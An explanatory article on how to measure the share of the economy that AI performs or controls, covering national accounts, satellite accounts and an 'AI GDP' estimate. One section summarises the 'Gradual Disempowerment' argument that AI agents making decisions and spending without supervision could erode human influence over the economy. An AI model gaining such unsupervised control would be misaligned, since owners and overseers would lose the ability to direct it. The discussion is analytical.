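# How much of the economy AI performs or controls, and how to tell who controls an AI-run firm

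## What it means for AI to perform or control economic activity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers, draft contracts and set prices for firms that people own. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or messages. In a few experiments, they have managed whole small businesses. No official statistic gives AI's share of an economy, a phrase that can mean several things. The AI-performed share is the part of work or output that AI systems produce, whoever directs them. The AI-controlled share is the part of economic activity in which an AI system makes the important decisions, whether people or AI systems do the work.

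The share of a firm's work that AI performs can differ greatly from the share of its decisions that AI controls. A translation agency might have AI draft every page while a human editor decides which jobs to take, what to charge and what to send out. AI would then perform most of the work but control almost nothing. At a delivery company where software assigns routes and sets pay for human drivers, the software makes most of the daily decisions, although people do nearly all the work.

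### The accounting terms

Economists usually measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates it for the United States, and BEA's *Glossary* (2016) defines it as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a period, less the value of goods and services it uses up in production. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a mill sells $1 of flour to a baker who makes it into bread and sells the bread for $3, the sales add up to $4, but that total includes the flour twice.

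The same subtraction for a single firm gives its value added, which is what its output sells for minus the goods and services it buys from others and uses up (its intermediate inputs). The baker's value added is $2. GDP equals the sum of all producers' value added, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products.

BEA uses a kayak maker to explain intermediate inputs and value added. The maker's fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy are intermediate inputs, and its revenue minus their cost is its value added. The maker uses that value added to pay one employee and local taxes, and keeps the rest as profit. Value added is therefore also the sum of wages, taxes and profit. "Wages" here include the employer's pension and insurance contributions. "Profit" here means gross operating surplus, a broad national accounting measure from which the firm still has to cover interest and the wear on its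 equipment.

In the same vocabulary, capital consists of produced things that a firm uses repeatedly for more than a year, such as buildings, machines and software. A firm that buys servers to run an AI model acquires capital, while one that pays a monthly fee for an AI service buys an intermediate input, even if the AI does the same job in both cases.

None of these terms refers to who makes decisions. National accounts record transactions between institutional units, which are entities that can own assets, incur liabilities and transact in their own right. An AI agent that orders stock for a firm is not such a unit, so the accounts record the firm as the buyer, just as they would if a clerk had placed the order. GDP does not measure control, and *Chapter 1* of the United Nations' draft 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, repeats statisticians'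 routine advice that it does not directly measure well-being either.

### Four quantities

"The AI economy" often means the industry that makes AI. The size of that industry is the value added of the firms that design the chips, train the models and sell the services. Their value added is much less than their sales because they buy many of their inputs from other firms. An AI vendor needs servers, developers, energy, semiconductors and cloud computing (BEA 2026), much of which it buys in this way. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the revenue of Britain's AI companies at £23.9 billion and their value added at £11.8 billion, about half.

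Even this quantity is hard to find for the United States. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by three Bureau of Economic Analysis economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), notes that the detailed tables behind US GDP distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category that is only AI. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate roughly $250 billion for 2025 using their own measure, AI GDP, which treats the AI sector as a separate country trading with the human economy.

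Spending on AI includes subscriptions, usage fees, and the chips and buildings of data centers. It can far exceed the domestic production it pays for. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes an American investment boom that relies heavily on imported chips, servers and networking equipment. If a US company pays $100 million for servers from abroad, investment and imports each rise by $100 million. GDP subtracts imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Spending can also understate how much AI is used, because users pay nothing for a free chatbot, however much work it does.

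The AI-performed share of the economy is the work AI does. Firms receive no invoice for that work, and spending on AI can be high while AI does little of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, found that investment in data centers had climbed sharply while most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Counting the firms that use AI is also a poor measure. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites a large Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 6% of US firms regularly used AI in 2018, but 18% when the researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees. Neither figure measures the share of work AI does, because a firm with one AI tool in one office counts as much as a firm of the same size where AI does most of the work.

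Control gets the least official attention of the four. The director of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) divides the measurement of AI into three problems: its impact on workers and productivity, where and how much people use it, and how much AI production contributes to the economy (Arora 2026). None of these covers who or what makes a firm's decisions. BEA promised experimental statistics on the third problem within the year.

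### One firm, four answers

The numbers can differ widely, as a hypothetical firm illustrates. In a year, it sells $10m of its product and buys $4m of intermediate inputs, including $0.3m of AI services. Its value added is therefore $6m. Ignoring taxes, that consists of $2m in wages and $4m in profit.

AI agents do 60% of a firm's work, measured by what it would cost in wages to have people do it. The agents' share would cost $3m, and all the work would cost $5m. The agents also set the firm's prices and place its orders with suppliers. One person owns the firm and can switch the agents off.

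| Basis | Calculation | AI's share | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0.3m of AI services ÷ $10m of revenue | 3% | How much of the firm's revenue goes to AI vendors? |
| Work | $3m ÷ ($3m + $2m) | 60% | How much of the work do AI systems do? |
| Routine decisions | Prices and orders the agents decide ÷ all prices and orders | Nearly 100% | Who runs the firm from day to day? |
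| Ownership | Part of the firm that AI owns ÷ the whole firm | 0% | Who has the right to the profit, and to stop the agents? |

All four figures are correct. AI matters more to this firm than "3%" suggests, and humans still have some say in it even though another figure is "nearly 100%". The size of the AI industry is a separate question. The vendor receives the $0.3m as revenue, but if it resembles the average British AI company, only about $0.15m of that is its own value added.

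Each percentage also depends on choices of denominator and price that a headline would leave out. AI services are 3% of the firm's revenue but 7.5% of its purchases. The 60% figure comes from valuing the agents' work at the wages people would have earned. At the price the firm actually pays, the agents account for $0.3m of $2.3m, or 13%. The two figures differ because the agents cost a tenth of what people would, and the gap grows as AI gets cheaper. If the vendor halved its price, spending on AI would fall from 3% to 1.5% of revenue, so anyone tracking only spending would record a decline even though the agents did the same work.

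Counting decisions gives a five-cent change in one item's price the same weight as closing a product line. If the owner keeps the few large decisions, such as whether to borrow or enter a new market, the "nearly 100%" figure mostly reflects routine decisions and overstates AI's control of the firm. The ownership figure can understate that control, since it would stay at 0% even if the owner never looked at the firm again.

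Suppose the same firm hired people for all the work instead of using agents, and sold just as much. It would pay $5m in wages. Its intermediate inputs would fall to $3.7m, because it would no longer buy AI services, and its value added would be $6.3m, of which $1.3m would be profit.

| | People do all the work | Agents do 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10m | $10m |
| Intermediate inputs | $3.7m | $4m |
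| Value added | $6.3m | $6m |
| Wages | $5m | $2m |
| Profit | $1.3m | $4m |

The agents thus lower the firm's value added slightly, by the $0.3m it now pays the vendor. The firm's accounts show $3m less in wages and $2.7m more in profit, but not that AI did $3m of work. An owner who had found a way to do without the work would report an even larger gain.

### Who wants which number

Finance ministries care about that shift from wages to profit because income and payroll taxes bring in most of the revenue of advanced economies. Korinek and McKelvey argue that planners need to know how quickly AI will erode the wages on which those taxes fall. They add that nobody can say how much a direct tax on AI would raise without knowing the size of the tax base.

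A planner needs the work share to forecast how much tax revenue will be lost, and the figures for AI spending and profit to judge what could replace it. In the invented firm, suppose wages are taxed at 15% and the people the agents replaced find no other taxed work. The government then loses 15% of $3m, or $0.45m a year. Recovering that from a tax on AI services would require a rate of 150%, because the firm buys only $0.3m of them. A tax of about 17% on the additional profit would raise the same sum.

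Central banks set interest rates partly by estimating how much the economy can produce without overheating, which they infer from the national accounts. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to raise the interest rate that would keep the economy in balance, as it absorbs electricity, equipment and skilled labor. They expect conventional statistics to show this only weakly and late, so the useful figures for central banks are the AI industry's investment and productive capacity. They do not claim that mismeasurement affects headline GDP much today, but they argue that it may grow quickly once AI substitutes closely for labor, and that statistics take years to build.

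Labor economists want to know AI's share of the work, broken down by task and occupation, and what happened to the people who used to do that work. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Nathan Goldschlag warns that each statistic has to come from the right kind of respondent. Surveys of workers are good for learning how workers see their jobs, but poor for learning why firms hire or lay off. At the invented firm, the remaining staff could report whether they use AI, but a survey of them would leave out the people the agents replaced. Management could explain the layoffs, but a survey that asked only whether the firm uses AI would record a "yes" and miss the 60%. Carollo and colleagues judge the effects of AI on the US labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed.

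The percentage of work done by AI is of little use to authorities that combat money laundering. They need to know the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names are on the register. Here that is the sole owner, and would be even if the agents did all the work. The beneficial owner is harder to determine when a chain of other companies hides that person, or when the person on record has stopped directing the business and an agent keeps running it.

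The decision share matters most to researchers who worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve human wants largely because they depend on people to do the work and, with the income from it, most of the buying. In the United States, labor receives around 60% of GDP and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces the labor, that income no longer goes to workers, and if AI also chooses suppliers and investments, people make fewer decisions. GDP could grow strongly throughout. The paper therefore calls for statistics on AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the money AI systems spend without supervision. The last of these is easy to confuse with spending on AI. The invented firm spends $0.3m on AI services, while its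 agents commit $4m if they place every order.

Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how far the process has gone. A skeptic can fairly reply that the owner of this firm has lost nothing, because the owner takes the profit, can change the agents' instructions and can turn them off. The disagreement is over how much the right to turn them off is worth. With revenue at $10m, going back to human workers would cut profit from $4m to $1.3m, which is expensive but possible. Suppose that rivals adopt agents too, and competition drives the firm's revenue down to $8m for the same volume of sales. The firm would still make $2m a year with agents but would lose $0.7m a year with human workers. The owner would still have the legal right to turn the agents off, but doing so permanently would probably mean closing the firm.

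Firms also depend on electricity in this way, and nobody thinks the power company runs them, but AI agents, unlike electricity, choose prices and suppliers. An owner who reads the agents' decisions, overrules some of them and could move to another vendor is in a much stronger position than one who can only switch the agents off, yet their firms would have identical figures in every row of the table of shares above.

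## How the national accounts record AI today

The same AI model can raise GDP, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on who pays for it, for how long, and where the vendor produces the service. The table shows how the accounts record $100 of AI activity, assuming that the buyer's other sales and purchases stay the same and that domestic vendors buy only from domestic suppliers.

| What happens | How statisticians record it | Direct effect on GDP |
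|---|---|---|
| A firm pays a domestic vendor for a monthly subscription | Intermediate input | None |
| A household pays a domestic vendor for a subscription | Final consumption | +$100 |
| A firm buys custom AI software that it will use for years | Investment in software | +$100 |
| A firm's own staff build a model at a cost of $100 | Investment in software or research | +$100 |
| A firm imports AI servers | Investment, offset by imports | None |
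| A firm pays a foreign vendor for a monthly subscription | Imported intermediate input | −$100 |
| A household uses a free chatbot that costs the vendor $100 to run | No sale | None |

A firm's $100 subscription to a domestic AI service has no direct effect on GDP because the firm's extra costs offset the vendor's extra sales. If the vendor is abroad, GDP falls because the firm's costs still rise but the production takes place in another country. The firm presumably expects to earn or save more than $100 from the subscription, but any saving that comes from paying less in wages does not raise GDP.

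### Renting, buying and building

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The vendor's value added is $25, of which $20 goes to its staff and $5 is profit. The software company's value added is $75. The two amounts add up to $100, the price of the finished program.

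The three economists warn against treating $25 as AI's contribution to the program's value, because the tool probably also made the programmers more productive. Any such gain becomes part of the software company's operating surplus, and nobody can separate it from the rest.

The length of a software license can change how the accounts record it. The UN's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), classifies a license that runs for more than a year as an asset of the user. For practical reasons, it does the same for a one-year license that renews automatically. It classifies a shorter license as a service. If two firms paid the same amount for the same AI tool, one under a two-year license and the other month by month, only the first firm's license would add to investment and GDP.

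A household's subscription to an AI tool is final consumption however long it runs, because the household is not using the tool to produce something for sale. If a self-employed designer buys the same plan for work, it is an intermediate input. The vendor may not know whether a customer is buying for home or work, so statisticians must estimate how much of its revenue comes from each.

As an example of a model built in-house, Highfill and colleagues imagine a telecommunications company that does $50 of AI research and then builds a $50 customer service program around it. Both amounts count as investment, and GDP rises by $100, as it would if the company had bought a $100 program from a domestic supplier. All $100 appears as the company's operating surplus. The accounts already count salaries, which paid for most of the work, as a cost, so the new asset raises the company's output without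 raising its costs.

Statisticians usually value such an asset by adding up what it cost to make, because nobody sells it. A model that cost $50m to train enters the accounts at about $50m, whether it later earns billions or its owner abandons it after a month.

### Data centers and foreign suppliers

The national accounts record a single data center under many entries. *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026), published by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles Britain's accounts, lists where each part goes. The structure, including its wiring and ventilation, counts as investment in buildings. Servers count as investment in information technology equipment, backup generators as other machinery, and AI models as software. Once the center is running, its electricity is an intermediate input, its engineers' pay is part of wages, and its hosting fees are output.

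None of these entries is labeled "data center". ONS also classifies each business by its main activity, so when a property company owns a data center, the investment appears under real estate. A new industry classification, which ONS plans to use in 2031 at the earliest, will not solve this problem. An experimental ONS measure puts British investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2bn in 2025. That figure excludes cooling systems, power distribution equipment, server racks and all spending by property companies, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*.

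Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate how much the US data center buildout had raised GDP. The buildout alone had raised it by only about 0.3%, mainly because American companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the effect to about 0.6%. Both figures are simulated differences from an economy without the boom, and they include the effect of higher interest rates holding back other investment, such as housing. The figures do not measure AI's share of production, and Furman stresses that they come from just one model.

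Imported servers contribute more to GDP once they start working, because the services they provide are domestic output. GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation. Suppose a company imports $60m of servers that last four years and earns $20m a year from them after paying for electricity and other inputs. GDP includes $20m each year, although $15m replaces the value that the servers lose. Net domestic product, which subtracts this depreciation, would include $5m.

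When a firm uses AI hosted abroad, the service is an import for the firm's country and an export for the vendor's. But cloud companies can move a job between servers in different countries, so it may be hard to tell where production took place. The UN draft recommends following the payments, which are easier to trace. If a country has no cloud industry of its own, its businesses' spending on these services is a reasonable estimate of its imports of them.

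### Why wages become profit

In the previous section's hypothetical firm, AI agents replaced $3m of wages for a fee of $0.3m, and profit rose by $2.7m. Whenever an AI service replaces an employee and sales hold steady, the firm's wages fall by the employee's salary, its purchases rise by the vendor's fee, and the owners keep the difference as profit.

The vendor's price determines how the two companies share the gain. If the vendor charged $2m instead of $0.3m, the firm's profit would be $2.3m instead of $4m. The vendor would receive the other $1.7m and divide it among its own suppliers, staff and owners. Competition could also force the firm to cut its prices, which would give its customers part of the gain.

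If the vendor and its suppliers are domestic, GDP is the same at either price. The firm and the vendor's supply chain together add $6.3m, the same amount the firm added alone when people did all the work. GDP rises only if the firm sells more or the people it let go produce something elsewhere. If a foreign vendor charged $2m, domestic value added would fall to $4.3m. A country could therefore automate much of its office work and at first record lower GDP, even though its firms were producing as much as before.

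### What the 2008 and 2025 rules say

Most countries base their accounts on the System of National Accounts (SNA). According to the Office for National Statistics paper *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, British GDP still follows the 2008 edition, which treats software and research and development as assets but does not mention AI. Under those rules, AI models already count as investment but are grouped with all other software.

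The 2025 edition keeps the UN's basic framework from 2008. The draft chapter on digitalization renames the software category "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report the AI part separately. A machine with AI built into it, such as a robot, is still classified as equipment. The learning that software does while people use it doesn't count as new investment, because it costs little, but statisticians may assume that such software lasts longer. After a comment during the consultation that the chapter did not explain AI services, the editors proposed adding "artificial intelligence computing services" to the paragraph on cloud computing, according to the UN's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

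The larger change is in how data is counted. The 2025 edition treats data as a produced asset if a business records and stores it digitally, benefits from it directly and uses it for more than a year. Suppose a company spends $5m collecting customer records and $10m training a model on them. Under the 2008 rules, the $10m is investment and the $5m is a running cost. Under the new rules, both are investment, so GDP is $5m higher for the same activity. If the records are useful only for that one model, statisticians may instead add their cost to the value of the software.

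The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* estimates UK investment in data at £287–303 billion that year, or 11–12% of value added. Counting this investment might raise recorded GDP by less than that, because the accounts already include some closely related spending, such as investment in databases.

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new edition in March 2025, although Britain, the EU and some others had worried about budgets and about comparing countries that switch at different times, according to *2025SNAについて* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025). The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) then adopted a resolution on it without a vote on June 10, according to the record of *System of National Accounts 2025* (ECOSOC, 2025).

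Adoption by countries will take much longer. The UN's implementation strategy sets a target of 2029–2030, and the IMF (2026) still gave those dates in January. The ISWGNA, the group of international organizations that manages the SNA, says the dates are only guidelines. Eurostat is revising the EU's version of the rules, according to EU Reporter. Some countries have already begun measuring data. Canada's statisticians, for example, have worked on estimates since 2019 (ISI, *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada*, 2025). Since the draft only encourages a separate AI figure, a country could adopt the new rules in full and still not publish one.

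### Building a satellite account for AI

A satellite account is a supplementary table, consistent with GDP, that brings together data on an activity spread across industries. BEA has built them for tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy, which it estimated at 10% of US GDP in 2022. Most satellite accounts start from the supply and use tables, which show what each industry produces and who buys it. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps for AI: deciding which products to include, isolating the AI part of each, and using the tables to work out output, value added, jobs and pay by industry.

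How much AI the accounts record depends on how AI is defined. The US Patent and Trademark Office counts AI hardware as AI, while the Census Bureau's definition covers "computer systems and software" that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Highfill and colleagues suggest including chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and R&D, but leave open whether to include data center construction. Arora's description of the statistics that BEA has promised includes both data center construction and energy use, so BEA may be planning a wider account than its economists first outlined.

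Once the scope is fixed, the arithmetic is simple. For each product:

AI value added = output × AI share of output × value added per dollar of output

Suppose a country produces $500bn of software, of which 10% is AI, and the software industry's value added is 60 cents per dollar of output. AI software then accounts for $50bn of output and $30bn of value added. If the industry employs three people per $1m of output, AI software accounts for 150,000 jobs. Suppose the country also makes $100bn of chips, of which 40% are for AI, with value added of 50 cents per dollar of output. AI chips then add $20bn of value added, bringing the total to $50bn.

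The AI shares are the least reliable part of the estimate. If AI made up 15% of software instead of 10%, the total would be 30% higher, at $65bn. The ratios are also averages for whole industries, so they would overstate value added and jobs at an AI developer that spends heavily on computing and employs few people. Such a company would have less of both per dollar of sales than an ordinary software company.

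BEA's own tables do not separate AI products, so the shares have to come from outside sources, and every one that Highfill and colleagues considered has serious defects. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. Chipmakers' annual reports do not always separate American production from foreign production. Employment surveys count data scientists and database architects, but many of them do no AI work, so the counts would at best give an upper limit. A government survey asked companies about AI research in 2019 and found 2,590 that paid for some, but later surveys have not asked consistently.

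Statistical agencies also do not collect prices specifically for AI products. Statisticians need a deflator, a price index that turns spending into a measure of quantity, to tell whether the AI industry is producing more or just charging more. Changing government surveys to fill these gaps would take many years. Adjusting AI output for quality raises further problems, which are best discussed with Korinek and McKelvey's method.

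BEA does not appear to have published its experimental statistics by early December 2026. It has published research on a different question, the effects of using AI, including the working paper that its *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* introduces. In September 2026 ONS set out its plan for a British account and named the product categories it considers relevant, but gave no estimates. In the United States, the closest thing to a finding from an official source is the statement by Carollo and colleagues that companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. Britain's AI sector study gives figures, but it covers AI companies rather than AI products across all industries.

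### Investment that the accounts treat as a cost

Even a complete satellite account would still use the existing rules about what counts as investment. In their Brookings essay, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that those rules miss much of what firms spend on AI. Firms curate data, write libraries of prompts, test models, retrain staff and reorganize work around the new tools. Much of this will be useful for years, but the accounts treat most of it as a running cost.

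The argument is too broad about model building. As the telecommunications example shows, national accountants already count in-house software and R&D as investment, even where a company's own books show them as expenses. The new SNA will count data as investment too. It still won't count retraining workers or reorganizing the business, which may be the most expensive part with AI.

Measured productivity therefore dips and then jumps, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm assigns some staff to redesign its work for AI. It pays them $1m in wages that year and loses $1m of sales because they are not doing their usual jobs. The next year, the firm produces more with the same number of employees.

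| | Before | Redesign year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10m | $9m | $10.6m |
| Intermediate inputs | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Recorded value added | $6m | $5m | $6.6m |
| Unrecorded investment | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| Value added including that investment | $6m | $6m | $6.6m |

Recorded productivity falls by 17% in one year and rises by 32% in the next. If the accounts counted the redesign as investment, productivity would stay level and then rise by 10%. An economist who saw only the recorded figures would think AI had first harmed the firm and then transformed it.

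But over the two years together, both measures show growth of 10%. Unrecorded investment lowers recorded growth only while it is increasing relative to output. If a constant 5% of true output goes unrecorded, GDP is 5% too low every year but grows at the right rate. For unrecorded investment to lower recorded growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, its share of output would have to rise from zero to almost 10%.

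This is one reason many economists doubted a similar argument, which blamed the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 on statistics that failed to capture smartphones and free internet services. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that annual output would have been about $3 trillion higher by then without the slowdown, a gap far larger than existing estimates of what the missing digital benefits were worth. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no worse in those that produced or used more digital technology. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that errors in measuring computer hardware had distorted productivity more before 2004 than afterwards, so correcting them made the slowdown in labor productivity look slightly worse.

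Unrecorded investment can still be large. Makridis and Brynjolfsson cite research that put uncounted spending on intangibles at about $800 billion in 2003, roughly 7% of US GDP. Some of that spending has since entered the accounts, because BEA began counting R&D as investment in 2013.

Nobody has a good figure for how quickly the unrecorded part is growing in AI's case. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect on total US productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to earlier causes. Furman believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs debatable. A supporter of the J-curve could answer that the statistics would show small gains while firms are still reorganizing. That answer is hard to refute without data on what firms spend on retraining and redesign. Those data are therefore worth collecting, but the difficulty of refuting the answer is a poor reason to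 add a large correction to GDP now.

### What a free chatbot is worth

The national accounts record some effects of a free chatbot, but no sale. The electricity it uses is part of a power company's output, and the cost reduces the AI vendor's surplus. If an employee uses it at work and the firm sells more as a result, the gain appears in the firm's value added. If someone uses it at home to plan a trip or understand a medical letter, GDP does not include the benefit. Under the UN draft, users who let the vendor collect data in return are not counted as producing a service, so there is no implicit payment to record.

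Some researchers measure what generative AI is worth to its users by finding out how much money they would accept to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that American users wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gave about $97 billion for 2024.

This figure is consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. GDP leaves out consumer surplus for every product, including tap water and antibiotics, so adding it for AI alone would exaggerate AI's size relative to other products. The estimate also includes people who pay for AI, and it depends on how well users can put a price on a month without AI.

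A method closer to normal accounting values a free service by what it costs to provide. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists two experimental papers, from 2016 and 2017, in which Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik valued free media this way. They treated free media as a trade in which viewers receive entertainment and supply their attention to advertisers, and valued it by the spending that supports it. The page lists no similar study of AI. If a chatbot cost its vendor $1 a month per user, the cost method would value it at $1, where the survey method gave $98. A more efficient chip would lower the cost-based value further, even though the user would get the same answers.

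Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest valuing the time that AI saves at home, using an expanded survey of how people spend their day. They acknowledge the economist Diane Coyle's objection that existing accounts value household work by the hours people put in, which stops making sense when a machine takes over the work. If a family needs one hour instead of two to do its paperwork, and statisticians value an hour at $20, the recorded value of the paperwork falls from $40 to $20 even though the family gets the same amount done. To avoid this, statisticians would have to treat the AI as household equipment and estimate the value of its services separately.

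The UN draft leaves headline GDP unchanged and offers an optional extended account for the free services of digital platforms. This keeps GDP tied to observable transactions. Central banks and finance ministries need such a measure because a government cannot tax consumer surplus or use it to repay debt.

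## Treating the AI sector as a separate economy

Korinek and McKelvey start from the machines that run AI. The chips in data centers use electricity whether the user pays, has a free plan or works for the company that owns them, so an estimate based on the power that AI data centers use covers all of this activity. The national accounts, by contrast, spread AI across dozens of industries and record no sale for a free chatbot.

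To turn computing into something like GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data center and AI research lab is in one island country. The country imports electricity, equipment and human labor from the rest of the economy, and exports answers, code and other AI output. Training a model for its own later use counts as investment. The country's GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of its final products minus the value of its imports.

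The imaginary border changes how the same activity is counted. Ordinary accounts treat most AI output as an intermediate input, but for the island it is an export, so it counts toward AI GDP. Ordinary accounts also include data center engineers' pay in the AI industry's value added, whereas AI GDP subtracts it because people are outside the island. New chips are imports, so they add nothing to AI GDP until they start working, like servers that a real country buys abroad.

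### From electricity to $250 billion

Korinek and McKelvey begin their calculation with projections of data center electricity use that Patel and colleagues published in 2024. They combine these with each chip type's power rating and share of the installed stock to work out how many hours the chips ran. Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts. If a data center uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours, its chips have run for a total of a million hours. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, the computing is worth $2m.

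They apply rental prices even to companies that own their chips, much as statisticians estimate a rent for people who live in their own homes. For each type of chip, they take the lowest contract price available, because large users buy on long contracts, and hold that price constant over time. This values computing in the United States at $37bn in 2023, $90bn in 2024 and $219bn in 2025.

The remaining steps turn the $219bn into AI GDP.

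| Item | How they estimate it | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | Half of $219.17bn | +$109.58bn |
| AI services | The other half, times 1.5 | +$164.38bn |
| Data center staff | A fixed number of staff for the rack space | −$0.38bn |
| Electricity | Use times the industrial price | −$11.90bn |
| Staff who build and run AI services | 10% of the computing that serves users | −$10.96bn |
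| AI GDP | | $250.7bn |

The factor of 1.5 is a markup for what companies earn from owning a model and from the software that delivers it to users. AI researchers' salaries don't appear because they would cancel out, entering once as part of the cost of a new model and once as imported labor.

US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so AI GDP was about 0.8% of it. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI GDP to the revenue of US passenger airlines. AI GDP grew by roughly 145% in both 2024 and 2025. They do not seem to have published a figure for 2026, but another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $614 billion, or roughly 2% of US GDP.

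Most of the $250.7bn is the rental value of hardware. Computing brings in $207bn after the cost of power and data center staff, and the markup on services adds $44bn after the cost of the staff who provide them. Like ordinary GDP, AI GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. AI chips lose value quickly, so a large part of the $207bn only pays to replace them.

### Which assumptions matter

The equal split between training and serving users looks like the weakest step, since Korinek and McKelvey had only anecdotal evidence for it. It turns out to matter little. Let C be the total value of computing, in billions of dollars, and i the share of it that serves users. Electricity and data center staff together cost $12.28bn. Then:

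AI GDP = C × (1 − i) + 1.5 × C × i − 0.1 × C × i − 12.28

AI GDP = C × (1 + 0.4i) − 12.28

With C at 219.17, AI GDP is $224bn if only a fifth of computing serves users, and $277bn if four-fifths does. Every dollar of computing adds at least a dollar to AI GDP whatever its use, and serving users adds only another 40 cents. The assumption also looks reasonable for 2025. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI split its computing about evenly that year between serving users and research and training, though more went to research and training in 2024.

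The markup was also about right for 2025, at least for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5bn in revenue and spent $2.7bn on serving users and $4.1bn on training. Those figures give a markup of about 1.7, with 40% of the computing used to serve users. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an AI GDP of $256bn, almost the same as before.

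A markup of 1.5 may already be too low for 2026. Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), compared with about 150% in 2025 based on Epoch AI's figures. If the 58% covers all of the company's computing, and half of that serves users, the markup has risen to about 3.4. Each dollar of computing would then add $2.17 to AI GDP before accounting for power and data center staff, compared with $1.20 under the original method. Anthropic has grown unusually fast, so the rest of the sector has probably changed less.

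An error in C matters most because it directly affects the total. Korinek and McKelvey checked their estimate against a second one built from worldwide chip sales, and the two agreed after allowing for the difference in coverage. The two estimates use largely independent data.

A rougher check, based on company spending, gives less support to Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $219bn for the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16bn on cloud computing in 2025. Adding Anthropic's $6.8bn gives about $23bn. Together, the two companies probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of that year. If everyone else paid the same prices, worldwide spending was $115–150bn. The two companies' share was smaller earlier in the year, but even an average of 12% would imply only $190bn worldwide,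 which is still less than the estimate for the United States alone.

Large customers may pay less than the contract prices in the paper, or the press reports may be incomplete. But the true American figure could also be lower. If it were a third lower and everything else fell in proportion, AI GDP would be $167bn, or about 0.5% of US GDP. That would change the estimate more than moving i from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8 would.

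AI companies received far less than the $164bn of "AI services revenue". According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at an annual rate of $6.5bn at the start of 2025 and $30bn at the start of 2026, so their combined revenue for 2025 was perhaps $15bn. One reason for the gap is that Korinek and McKelvey value free use as if someone had bought it at the standard markup, which they regard as an advantage over measures based on sales.

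Another reason is that much AI computing has nothing to do with chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta was using about half of its AI computing power to choose the posts and advertisements people see. A power-based estimate includes the chips that rank Instagram feeds in the AI economy, even though nobody buys the feed itself and advertisers pay for places in it.

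### How prices turn 2.4-fold growth into 39-fold growth

Spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. To find out how much more AI output that spending bought, Korinek and McKelvey built a deflator from prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models.

Demirer and colleagues had sorted the models on OpenRouter into tiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard ability tests. Each week they recorded the price per million tokens (word fragments) of the cheapest model in each tier. Korinek and McKelvey linked the monthly price changes within tiers into a Fisher index, which averages two calculations, one weighted by customers' purchases in the earlier month and the other by their purchases in the later month. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears.

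The price of a token at fixed capability fell about 35-fold a year, or 97%. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold (35 ÷ 2.2), or 94%. Since spending grew 2.4-fold while the price of an answer fell 16-fold, the output that AI served to users grew about 39-fold.

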